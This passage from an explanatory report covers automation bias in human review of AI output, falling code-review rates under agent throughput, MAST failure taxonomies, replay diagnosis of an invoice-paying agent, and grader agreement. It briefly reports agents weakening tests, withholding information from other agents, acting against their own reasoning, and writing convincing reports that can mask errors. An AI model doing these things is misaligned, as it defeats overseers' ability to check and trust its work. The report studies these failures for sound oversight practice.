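| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers supplied the suggestions themselves rather than using a working product, and a product that was wrong 12 times in 40 would be a bad one. The percentages therefore don't apply to a hospital, but they show that trained people can give up a judgment they would probably have got right.

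In a trial from the summer of 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% on average and the others 84.9%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. Their average includes the three cases with sound advice, so the drop on the other three was probably about twice as large. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

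*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 experimental studies, most often in healthcare, with a total of 19,774 participants. Most of the studies found that people relied too much on AI. Three found no automation bias. In one of these, people followed the AI selectively, when its advice fitted a stereotype they already held. Romeo and Conti searched specifically for studies of over-reliance, so their review can't show how common over-reliance is in ordinary work. It is more useful for finding out what increases or reduces it.

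### Expertise, explanations and time

Romeo and Conti conclude that professional experience protects people best against wrong automated advice. When 30 doctors read heart traces, a wrong automatic diagnosis cut accuracy from about 85% to 42% among cardiology specialists, but from 86% to 27% among the rest. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the US military academy at West Point followed wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks less often than the general public.

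A reasonable objection to many of these experiments is that they test people who have no reason to care. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four had experts doing tasks from their own work, and the bias was much weaker in similar studies that did find it. Many of the other participants were online workers who earn more by finishing quickly.

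A bookkeeper would therefore probably do better than Beck and colleagues' volunteers. But the radiologists were experts doing a familiar task, and even the most experienced got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. The company shouldn't assume that its bookkeepers catch nearly every error.

In several of the studies that Romeo and Conti reviewed, explanations made people more confident or more trusting without making them more accurate. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research in which explanations did reduce over-reliance when checking the answer was easier than working it out alone. An explanation for an invoice should therefore name the order line that the reviewer needs to check.

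In one experiment that Romeo and Conti describe, people made a decision, saw the AI's answer, and then made a final decision. The less time they had for the final decision, the more the AI's answer swayed them, while more time with the evidence beforehand made them trust their own judgment. People resisted the AI's suggestions better on spatial puzzles, even when they had to hurry. In a study on hiring, telling people that the AI could make mistakes led them to check more, but stressing their responsibility had no significant effect.

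### When reviewers can't keep up

At software companies, agents have already produced work faster than people can review it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied one company with 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before someone merges it into the product.

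The 564 developers who were active in at least three months averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. That increase includes the effect of changes that affected everyone. The preferred estimate by He and colleagues of the gain from AI itself is about 1.5 times. The company's total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times the earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times.

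| Share of pull requests with | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| An automated review | About 19% | About 84% |
| A human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |

People reviewed more pull requests in total, but a smaller share of them. For every 100 pull requests before, there were 310 at the end, and the number that no human reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled.

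The share of pull requests that developers merged stayed roughly flat, going from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. So the extra work didn't pile up unused. The figures are also decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, since a lot of broken code would probably have led to more reverts.

The merge and revert rates don't show that the reviews were good. Like the approval rate for permission prompts, the merge rate stays high if reviewers stop looking. A revert happens only if somebody notices a problem and decides to undo the change instead of repairing it. According to estimates by He and colleagues, bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. They couldn't tell whether the fixes were for old or new defects, and they say they can't rule out a decline in quality.

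At the invoice company, supplier complaints can reveal mistakes in finished work, as reverts do, but a supplier who has received the same payment twice may not complain.

Data from other software projects also suggest that review is becoming less thorough. Across 224 organisations, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found fewer human comments per thousand lines of code, both on changes written with AI and on those written without it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular projects, though someone may have read them without commenting.

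That 61% pools all pull requests, so a few very busy projects can dominate it. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) calculated a rate for each project first and found that the typical project merged almost nothing without review. Projects that did skip reviews seemed to decide which changes to review based on risk. They merged 69% of agents' changes to tests without review, but only 25% of agents' bug fixes. Skipping review of test changes is questionable, because a test that an agent has weakened may not catch the agent's later mistakes.

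### What the experts saw

Some work passes every mechanical check and is still not good enough. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect that the data in a table has changed from the data a model was built to handle. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 for model use, plus computing time for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results.

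The agents did all of the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied a script that reproduced every result. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their conclusions look better. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The experts mostly found flaws that the automatic reviews had already caught. The agents could send drafts to a separate AI reviewer, which never accepted one. The expert on personas objected that the agent had apparently hand-picked the traits it tested, and the AI reviewer had also called them hand-picked. The other expert called it a "huge leap" to go from a few failed attempts to the claim that no method of that kind could work, and the AI reviewer had made a similar point.

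The experts considered these flaws reasons to reject the work, while the AI reviews listed them alongside many minor concerns and usually ended in a "weak reject". The agents then treated all the criticisms as about equally important, adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they should have started again. They also gave too much weight to the opinion of one outside AI tool, which recommended accepting early drafts.

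The simplest failure was that both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which a program could have checked in a second.

The sample was only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and they had their own ideas about how to answer the questions. The agents produced no good paper to test the AI reviewers on, so those reviewers may reject everything. A repeat of one task with GPT-5.6 Sol ran into many of the same problems. Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with newer models.

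An expert reviewing the invoices is most useful for questions that the records can't answer. Suppose the agent pays for 40 chairs and then for another 60, and both invoices match their orders. Only someone who knows that the office has 60 employees would ask why it needs 100 chairs. A reviewer should also say which findings are serious, because a wrong bank account is easy to miss among ten remarks about formatting.

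### How many results to review

The company can't ask an expert about every invoice, so it has to choose some. If it picks them at random, it can also learn something from the result about the invoices that nobody reviewed.

Suppose a bookkeeper reviews 60 random invoices and finds no errors. If a share p of all invoices is wrong, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − p)^60. That chance is 16% at an error rate of 3%, and slightly less than 5% at an error rate of 5%. So the bookkeeper can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 5%, which still allows almost 50 wrong invoices in 1,000.

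The sample size n needed for a stricter limit p is the solution to (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p). For a limit of 1%, n is 298.1, so the company needs 299 clean results, about as many as in the agent's first trial.

| Random results reviewed, all correct | Error rate still possible | Wrong invoices per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 49 |
| 299 | 1.0% | 10 |
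| 2,995 | 0.1% | 1 |

Dividing three by the number of clean results gives roughly the upper limit on the error rate. A single error in the sample raises the number of results needed for the 1% limit from 299 to 473. If the company only wants to know about one month's 1,000 invoices, 258 clean results are enough to rule out ten or more errors, because it has checked about a quarter of the invoices.

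This assumes that the reviewer notices every error in the sample. If reviewers catch only 80%, the company needs 373 clean results to get below 1%. If they catch 31%, as in Beck and colleagues' test with rule errors, it needs 965. In that case, the error rate could still be as high as about 16% after 60 clean results.

Random samples can also miss problems in small groups. If 20 of the 1,000 invoices are in a foreign currency, a random sample of 60 has a 29% chance of including none of them. The company should therefore also review some high-risk invoices, such as those with partial deliveries, foreign currencies, amounts just below the approval threshold or several failed lookups.

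Reviewers have to count errors in the random and risky groups separately. Suppose they find one error in 60 randomly chosen invoices and six in 40 risky ones. The best estimate of the error rate for the whole month comes from the random sample alone and is about 1.7%, though it is rough because it rests on a single error. The combined rate of 7% doesn't apply to all invoices because 40 of the 100 were chosen for their risk.

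### Redoing some items blind

For some of the sample, a bookkeeper should redo the work before seeing the agent's result. They get the invoice and the records, and write down whether to pay and how much.

Romeo and Conti describe several experiments that support this. People who saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own judgment were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. Another experiment tested three methods, one of which was having people decide first. As a group, the methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did, but people liked them less.

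People who decide before seeing the AI's answer can cling to their own even when the AI is right. In one medical study, seeing the AI's answer first improved accuracy overall, although its wrong answers misled people more. If the bookkeeper and the agent disagree, a third person should therefore settle the case from the records.

Redoing an invoice blind takes about five minutes, which costs €3.33 at €40 an hour. A careful review that starts from the records costs nearly as much, say €3, so the company might as well redo many of its sampled invoices blind. That isn't true of a 60-page contract, which could take a day to redo.

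### Planting known errors

The company can test its reviewers the same way it tests its approvers, by mixing altered copies of correct invoices into the review pile. The reviewers know this happens but not which invoices are altered, and the copies never enter the accounts.

The planted errors should be of different kinds. A reviewer who catches every pair of swapped digits may still miss errors in delivery charges, and a single average could hide that weakness. The pile should also include some unusual but correct invoices, since otherwise a reviewer who rejects anything odd would look perfect.

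If reviewers catch 24 of 30 planted errors, their estimated catch rate is 80%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 61% to 92%. That range is narrow enough to distinguish a good review from a useless one.

It's less clear whether planted errors also make people more careful. In one study that Romeo and Conti cite, people who saw a system's weaknesses early made fewer mistakes later but underestimated the system. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, three wrong figures at the start did not change how people judged the rest.

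### When a review pays for itself

The average saving from reviewing a result is the error rate, times the share of errors that reviewers catch, times the loss avoided by catching an error. The review is worthwhile if this saving is more than the review costs.

Suppose 5% of results are wrong, reviewers catch 80% of the errors, and each error they catch saves $400. Reviewing a result is then worth an average of 0.05 × 0.80 × $400 = $16. If the review costs $6, the company gains $10 per result. With the other figures unchanged, reviewing would lose money if the error rate fell below about 1.9%, or if reviewers caught fewer than 30% of the errors. If they caught 31%, as people did with rule errors, each review would be worth $6.20, only 20 cents more than it costs.

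This calculation counts only the loss that the review can still prevent. If the company recovers half of the money from wrong payments, a €600 error counts as €300. If reviewers wrongly question 2% of correct invoices and each question takes €20 of work to settle, these false alarms add about €0.40 to the cost of each review.

Suppose 920 of the company's 1,000 monthly invoices are routine, and the other 80 involve partial deliveries or foreign currencies. Reviewing an invoice costs €3, and the error rates below include only errors that the automatic check missed.

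| | Routine | Partial delivery or foreign currency |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices a month | 920 | 80 |
| Error rate | 0.1% | 4% |
| Errors that reviewers catch | 80% | 80% |
| Loss avoided per error caught | €300 | €300 |
| Value of one review | €0.24 | €9.60 |

Reviewing all 80 awkward invoices costs €240 and saves about €768. Reviewing all the routine ones would cost €2,760 and save about €221, so it isn't worth it.

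The company should still review a random 60 of the 1,000 each month, for another €180. These reviews mostly lose money by the cost rule, but the company can't apply the rule without an error rate, and the 0.1% in the table is only a guess until someone checks it. If reviewers find no errors in the first month, the overall rate is probably below 5%. After five months without errors, the company has 300 results, and the rate is probably below 1% if the reviewers catch every error, or below about 1.25% if they catch 80%. The count has to start again when the company changes the model, the harness or the instruction, because the old results came from a different agent.

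## Finding out why a run failed

Suppose a reviewer finds that the agent paid the chair invoice for €4,265, although it was instructed never to treat an unlisted delivery charge as a match. The agent may have read a faulty order record that included the charge. The harness may have dropped part of the instruction from a long context. Or the model may have received the full instruction and failed to follow it. Each cause needs a different fix, and a stronger model won't help much if the order record was wrong.

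People who claim that bad data and vague criteria cause more failures than weak models often support this with a single figure, that 79% of failures come from problems with specification and coordination.

### What MAST counted

The figure goes back to MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* A multi-agent system divides a job among several agents, so one might write code and another review it. Six experts read 150 transcripts from five such systems and sorted what went wrong into 14 failure modes. Three annotators tested the definitions on 15 transcripts and revised them until they mostly agreed with each other.

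OpenAI's o1 model then labeled all 1,642 transcripts from seven systems. In a comparison with human labels, o1 found 77% of the failure modes people had marked, and 83% of the ones it marked were right.

| Group | What the agent does | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Breaks a requirement of the task | 11.8% |
| | Steps outside its assigned role | 1.5% |
| | Repeats steps it has already finished | 15.7% |
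| | Loses the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Doesn't recognize when to stop | 12.4% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Restarts the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Doesn't ask when something is unclear | 6.8% |
| | Drifts away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Keeps information from another agent | 0.85% |
| | Ignores another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Acts differently from its own reasoning | 13.2% |
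| Task verification (23.5%) | Stops too early | 6.2% |
| | Checks the result only partly or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Checks the result wrongly | 9.1% |

The 14 shares add up to 100%, so they are shares of all the labels, not of failed runs. One run can have several labels, and successful runs can have them too.

An earlier version used just over 200 transcripts. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the shares of that version's three groups as 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30%. The 79% figure comes from adding the first two, which make 78.7%. In the current version they add up to 76.5%. *Maat* (2026), which proposes automatic checks on the work agents pass to each other, leaves out the shares of individual failure modes because they changed between revisions.

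### Why the 79% doesn't support the claim

The first group, which the earlier version called "specification issues", includes agents that break clear requirements, repeat finished steps and forget what happened earlier, so a failure in this group doesn't necessarily mean that someone wrote a vague instruction. Only one of the 14 definitions mentions unclear or incomplete information. That definition describes an agent that fails to ask about it, and accounts for 6.8% of the labels.

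No failure mode specifically covers bad input data. If the supplier file lists an old account and the agent correctly follows the file and pays into it, an annotator might find nothing wrong in the transcript, or might mark the check as incomplete.

The same data could support the opposite claim, but with no better basis, because a label describes what the agent did and not what would have prevented it. Blaming the model whenever an agent broke a requirement, left its role, repeated a step or contradicted its own reasoning would attribute 42% of the labels to weak models.

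Cemri and colleagues acknowledge this for the two modes in which agents disobey, writing that the cause can be the design of the system, a poor prompt or the limits of the model. In one example, they asked ChatDev, a system that simulates a software company, for a Wordle game, and the program it produced used a fixed list of words. When they explicitly asked for a game without a fixed word bank, ChatDev produced a fixed list again. They blame ChatDev's design, but a stronger model might also have followed the clearer request.

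Jha and colleagues studied agents that diagnose computer outages, and they report MAST shares for what they describe as their own transcripts. All 14 figures match the shares above to within rounding, so the figures were probably copied rather than measured separately.

### Changing the design or the model

Cemri and colleagues have better evidence for their view that design matters. They changed the design of ChatDev but kept the same model, GPT-4o. The original system solved 8 of 32 programming tasks, and a version with clearer role instructions solved 11. A version with a new workflow, in which work continued until it reached a limit or one agent confirmed that the others' objections had been settled, solved 13. Even with this improvement, 19 tasks still failed, and a similar redesign of a system for maths problems brought no clear gain with GPT-4.

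They also ran two open models in two systems, with 100 runs for each combination. Adding up the labels in the "system design" group gives these totals:

| Model | Labels in ChatDev | Labels in MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama, 7 billion parameters | 361 | 304 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion parameters | 230 | 51 |

In MetaGPT, another simulated software company, the better model reduced the number of "system design" labels by five sixths, although the design was the same. With Qwen, moving from ChatDev to MetaGPT had nearly as large an effect. Both models are old and small, so the totals are weak evidence about current agents, but they show that changing the model can remove most of the failures in a group named after design.

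### One agent design, three models

In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), three of whom co-wrote MAST, used its taxonomy to label 310 runs with more recent models. In each run, an agent had to find the cause of an outage from alerts, logs and measurements. The agent ran in the Codex harness with one of three models. Recall is the share of the true causes that the agent named. The verification rates come from Jha and colleagues' paper on the same kind of runs.

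| | Gemini 3 Flash | Kimi K2 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 100 | 105 | 105 |
| Mean recall | 75.5% | 28.6% | 12.4% |
| Failure modes per failed run | 2.6 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Failed runs with incorrect verification | 66% | 83% | 94% |
| Successful runs with incorrect verification | 14% | 43% | 50% |
| Runs that lost the conversation history | 0% | 7% | 24% |

How runs failed depended on the model. With GPT-OSS-120B, a small mismatch between the agent's reasoning and its actions often led it away from the task altogether. Failed runs with Gemini usually had fewer problems, which makes them easier to repair. The Gemini agent often found the right signals but stopped before checking its conclusion against them.

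Sebin and colleagues call incorrect verification fatal in one part of their article and recoverable in another. Both descriptions can seem right given the rates in the table. Half of GPT-OSS-120B's successful runs contained the mistake, so a run can succeed despite it, but for every model it was far more common in failed runs than in successful ones. Part of that difference follows from the definition, since an agent that confirms a wrong diagnosis has verified it incorrectly.

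The article recommends that the harness require outside evidence, such as a cleared alert, before a run can end. That seems sensible, but the article reports no test of it on these runs.

### The same models in another harness

Jha and colleagues did test a different harness. In the original one, the model decided what to look at, ran the tools and kept track of its own findings. In the new one, ordinary software does most of that work:

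1. The software picks one component of the failing system and collects the evidence about it.
2. The model labels that component as a cause, a symptom, healthy or undecided.
3. If the label has changed, the software tells the neighbouring components and has the model look at them again.
4. The search ends when no label changes any more or the budget runs out.

Suppose a database has run out of memory. The model first labels the shortage as the cause. The software then shows that a sale on the website had greatly increased traffic, and the model changes the label to "symptom". An agent that stopped at the first plausible answer would have told staff to restart the database, which would soon have run out of memory again.

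Each harness had three attempts at 35 outages. The table shows recall when an answer counts only if most of the attempts found it.

| Model | Original harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.3% | 94.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.6% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.7% | 88.6% |

Replacing GPT-OSS-120B with Gemini in the original harness raised recall by 69 percentage points, and replacing the harness while keeping GPT-OSS-120B raised it by 83. Either change would have prevented most of the failures, so it makes little sense to ask whether the model or the harness was the real cause.

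Recall dropped to zero for Gemini and Kimi and to 2.9% for GPT-5.1 when the agent's instructions described the new procedure but no software carried it out. Gemini did much worse with these detailed instructions than with the original ones. More detailed instructions can therefore hurt performance if they make the model do bookkeeping that software could do.

Jha and colleagues invented the harness they tested, and a language model scored the answers. The new harness is built for systems with known connections between components, and it used more than seven times as many input tokens with GPT-OSS-120B. But these points alone can't explain gains this large.

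Their analysis of the original harness also shows why it is hard to say which failures are data problems. In many failed runs, the decisive evidence existed but the agent never fetched it. Agents rarely ignored evidence they had. If the invoice agent never opens the delivery note, someone could blame missing data, a weak model or a harness that should have supplied the note automatically.

### Where the failures come from

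Taxonomies of failures differ depending on the records used to build them. Shah and colleagues took 385 faults from developers' reports in 40 agent software projects and sorted them into 34 types. The most common root causes were mismatched data formats (28.0%) and changes in other software the project depended on (21.9%). Strange behaviour by the agent made up only 6.8% of the symptoms.

A mismatched format means that one part of the program produced something another part couldn't read, such as an empty value where the next step expected a number. That is different from bad business data, so the finding supports blaming data less strongly than it seems to. Shah and colleagues also sampled closed reports and completed repairs to the software. If an agent failed because its model couldn't do the task, no developer could close the report by changing a line of code, so such failures would hardly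 appear in the sample.

Taxonomies built from transcripts have the opposite bias. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) sorts failures into ten modes of reasoning, control and action. Seven of them, such as overlooking earlier information or looping, describe the agent's reasoning or its control of the run. A transcript shows in detail what the agent did, but it can't show that the supplier file was out of date.

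How well MAST fits also depends on the kind of system. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that work for different owners and keep their own private context. Three of MAST's modes, which make up about a fifth of its labels, don't arise in such systems. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tried to match three of its own failures to MAST, and one fitted no single mode.

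Even with a suitable list, it's hard to find the cause by reading the transcript. Bi and colleagues inserted faults that made successful runs fail, so they knew the cause of each failure. The best ordinary LLM judge, GPT-5.1, got only 18.15% of its diagnoses right. Their own tool, which first turns the transcript into a structured graph, got between 28% and 54% right. In *MAESTRO* (2026), several judges received the same final answer and correct answer but still disagreed about why the system had failed.

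Failed runs are hard to diagnose partly because nearly every transcript contains mistakes. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined agents that debate a question before answering, and found at least one error in 91.2% of 500 successful debates. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%. The larger difference was that agents held on to a wrong view of the problem in 60% of failed debates, compared with 8% of successful ones. The first error in a failed run may therefore be one that agents usually correct, rather than the cause of the failure.

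### Replaying the run with one change

Rerunning the failed job with one thing changed and everything else the same is more reliable. If the agent pays the right amount when given the current order, then correcting the order was enough to prevent the failure.

Pitre and colleagues did something similar across many runs, giving the same questions to set-ups that differed in one respect. Letting agents look up documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on questions that require facts from several texts. Increasing the team from three to seven agents made no significant difference. AM-Bench also compares runs that differed in how much the instruction left out.

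For the invoices, the company needs to save the input files, the tool results, the instruction and the exact versions of the model and harness. The replay has to run on a test copy of the systems as they were that night, because a changed agent may look up something the first one didn't, which the recorded tool results won't include. The test copy also keeps the replay from sending real payments.

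The company then needs to run the job several times without changing anything. If the agent has a 30% chance of getting each failed invoice right on a second try, about 12 of 40 failures would come out right by luck, and the company would wrongly attribute them to whatever it had just changed. It can instead run each version five times, including the unchanged one, and count an invoice as rescued only if at least four runs are correct after the change and the unchanged version doesn't also pass that test. With a 30% chance per run, an invoice would get four or more correct runs only about 3% of the time, or roughly one invoice in 40.

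The company should judge every version by the same check of the records. Otherwise, a model may seem to rescue more invoices only because it writes more convincing reports.

To find the step that caused the failure, the company can also restart a run partway through. It restores the state from before a suspicious step, corrects only that step and lets the agent continue. Bi and colleagues look for the "decisive error", the one whose later effects best explain the failure. It may come well after the first mistake.

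### Forty failed invoices

Suppose the company has kept 40 failures from its first 4,000 invoices, when the agent still had the one-line instruction and an unreliable copy of the orders. It replays each one with corrected data, then with the full instruction, then with a stronger model. Including the replays with nothing changed, that makes 800 short runs.

Corrected data rescues 14 invoices, the full instruction 12 and the stronger model 18. These add up to 44, more than the number of failures, because some invoices have more than one sufficient remedy:

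| What rescues the invoice | Invoices |
|---|---|
| Only corrected data | 7 |
| Only the full instruction | 6 |
| Only the stronger model | 8 |
| Data or instruction | 1 |
| Data or model | 5 |
| Instruction or model | 4 |
| Any of the three | 1 |
| None of them alone | 8 |

An out-of-date bank account needs better data, and swapped digits need a better model or an automatic check. Other errors can be fixed by changing either what the agent is given or the model itself. If an order exists only as a faint scan and the agent reads €104.50 as €194.50, the company can enter the price in a proper field or use a model that reads the scan correctly. For an unexpected delivery charge, it can write a rule or use a model that stops to ask.

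Fixing the data and clarifying the criteria together rescue 24 of the 40 failed invoices, but a stronger model would also have rescued 10 of those 24. Bad data and vague criteria therefore account for 14 to 24 of the failures (35–60%), and the model accounts for 8 to 18 (20–45%), depending on where you count the 10 shared cases. A chart that gives each failure one cause has to choose a cause for each shared case, and that choice can decide which cause looks biggest.

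The company can avoid the argument by counting how many more invoices each repair fixes. Switching to the stronger model fixes 18 if the company does it first, but only 8 more if it has already corrected the data and the instruction. This assumes that the repairs don't interfere with each other, which the company can test by replaying the failures with all three in place.

Some of the 8 remaining invoices may need two changes at once, for example because the order was old and the supplier also added a charge. Others may have failed because of a fault in the harness, such as sending a payment request twice. The company should test a repaired harness as a fourth change.

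The company also has to replay invoices that went right. If the stronger model fixes 18 failures but gets 1% of the other 3,960 invoices wrong, the company ends up with about 62 errors instead of 40. The new model reduces total errors only if it gets fewer than about 0.45% of those invoices wrong. To be 95% confident that the rate is below that, the company needs about 660 replays without an error.

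### Which failures better models remove

Stronger models seem to make some kinds of failure much rarer. In the IBM and Berkeley runs, GPT-OSS-120B lost the conversation history 24% of the time, while Gemini never did. Gemini acted against its own reasoning in 31% of runs, compared with 94% for GPT-OSS-120B. Newer models have since overtaken all three models in those runs, so these problems have probably shrunk further.

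Faulty checking seems to decline more slowly. It appeared in two thirds of Gemini's failed runs and made up about a quarter of the failure modes in them, compared with less than a fifth for the other two models. Switching from CodeLlama to Qwen reduced the number of verification labels from 137 to 130 in MetaGPT but from 161 to 29 in ChatDev, so the result also depends on the harness.

Missing information is different, because a better model can't supply a fact that nobody gave it. In AM-Bench, the best model lost its lead when the instructions had gaps, and Park and Choi's stronger judge couldn't tell how visitors would react to a page. A good model can still notice the gap and ask about it, but someone has to find the answer.

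Faults in the surrounding software don't depend much on the model that runs the agent. If an update changes the format of purchase orders, every model receives the same unreadable record.

### Data and criteria against the model

The evidence supports a narrower version of the common claim. Supplying a fact or rule that an agent needs but lacks helps a great deal, and a better model is a poor substitute for it. The choice of model can still make a very large difference when the information is available, as it did for the IT agents. The claim also omits the harness, which made an even bigger difference for those agents.

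We can't rank these causes by comparing the sizes of their effects. AM-Bench removed whole goals from its instructions, and Cemri and colleagues compared a model with one more than four times its size. Leaving out less of the instructions, or comparing models closer in size, would have produced a smaller effect. A fair ranking would need to replay a random sample of real failures under every remedy, and nobody seems to have published such a study for ordinary business work.

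Starting with the data and the criteria is still practical, because a corrected supplier file and a clear rule about delivery charges remain useful when the company changes models. Without the rule, the company can't tell which payments were wrong. Whenever a new model comes out, the company can replay its saved failures and see which ones remain.

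## Setting the standard and answering for the result

Suppose the agent pays the chair supplier the right amount, into the right account, three weeks before the invoice is due. One bookkeeper marks the payment as correct, and another marks it as an error because the company prefers to keep its cash until the due date. Both have read the records properly, but the company has never decided whether paying early is a mistake, so the agent's error rate depends on who reviews the payments.

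### Why somebody has to decide

*Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a quality that a team can evaluate, such as accuracy, from a measure of it, such as a score, and from a criterion, such as "the score must be above 0.95". Choosing that threshold is a decision about values that people still have to make, however good their measurements are.

Suppose one version of the invoice agent pays four invoices a month wrongly and puts 40 on the exceptions list, while a more cautious version pays one wrongly and lists 160. If a wrong payment costs €300, the cautious version saves €900 a month. A bookkeeper needs ten hours to check the 120 extra exceptions, which costs €400. The cautious version therefore saves €500 a month overall, but 120 more invoices have to wait for a person before they're paid. Someone with authority over supplier relations has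 to decide whether that delay is acceptable.

### Writing criteria from real cases

Graders who write their own criteria can give very different scores. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three people trained to grade business school cases scored AI answers. On one case, their scores ranged from 0% to 100% because they used different rubrics (lists of grading criteria).

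Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) describe a fuller procedure in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, a white paper from Forum AI, which builds automated judges. They show senior experts real AI answers and have them explain their verdicts, instead of asking only for general principles. They turn the recurring reasons into written standards. Other experts, most of whom didn't help write the standards, then grade a set of answers without seeing each other's grades.

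The invoice company could do a small version of this:

1. Collect 60 invoices that the agent has finished, including about 20 awkward ones.
2. Have the accounts manager and a senior bookkeeper go through ten of them and explain why they would accept or reject each result. Write down every reason as a criterion, with one example that passes and one that fails.
3. Have two other bookkeepers grade the remaining 50 separately.
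4. Compare their grades, settle each difference and reword the criterion that caused it.
5. Freeze the criteria, grade all 60 again and keep them as a reference set.

One criterion might be "The payment went out no more than five days before the due date." For an invoice due on 30 June, a payment on 26 June passes and one on 9 June fails.

The second round of grading in step 5 is tedious, but without it the company would have graded the first and last invoices under different rules. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026), a study of software that uses language models, the reviewers likewise refined their guidelines on six pilot systems, then froze the guidelines and reviewed all 40 systems from scratch.

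### Measuring whether two graders agree

The obvious measure is the share of items on which two graders give the same verdict, but it can look good when the graders disagree about most of the bad work. Suppose two bookkeepers grade 100 invoices:

| | Second bookkeeper accepts | Second bookkeeper rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First bookkeeper accepts | 85 | 5 |
| First bookkeeper rejects | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 invoices. But each accepts 90% of them, and two people who accepted 90% at random would still agree on about 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

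κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The value is low because the two bookkeepers agreed on only five of the 15 invoices that at least one of them rejected.

Published work also shows high percentage agreement alongside a much lower kappa. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), two reviewers agreed on 93.2% of decisions about which test tasks were ready for release, but kappa was only 0.64. In *BIABench* (2026), which tests agents on analysing biological images, an expert and an LLM judge agreed on 97% of the 221 most critical items, with a kappa of 0.52. The expert failed only 8 of these items, and the judge also failed four of those. A judge that passed everything would have agreed with the expert on 96%.

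Teams usually set a minimum for kappa or a related measure of agreement. Goldfarb and colleagues require 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha, and *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), which grades AI advice, sets a target of 0.70 for kappa. These thresholds are conventions, and the estimates can be rough. When two experts in the Goldfarb study labeled about 150 news sources as state-controlled or not, alpha was 0.69, but the 95% interval ran from 0.52 to 0.83 because few of the sources were state-controlled. With 50 invoices, the company will learn more from reading each disagreement than from the coefficient.

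How well people agree depends a lot on what they are judging. In *MKA* (2026), which tests agents on professional tasks, human graders agreed 99.8% of the time because the criteria were factual checks, such as whether a number was within a set tolerance. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), two experts answered questions about blood cancer patients' records and agreed directly on only 326 of 500. Their agreement corrected for chance (kappa) fell from 0.69 on the simplest questions to 0.57 on the hardest.

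The company should therefore word as many criteria as it can so that they can be checked against the records. Someone can check "paid no more than five days early" by comparing two dates, but people would have to discuss what counts as "paid at a sensible time."

### Settling differences and keeping a reference set

Many disagreements do not matter. Among the 143 myeloma answers that went through adjudication and stayed in the study, 39% of the disagreements were between equivalent answers, 36% made no clinical difference, and only 8% were clinically significant. A standard that lists the differences to ignore can save graders much of this work.

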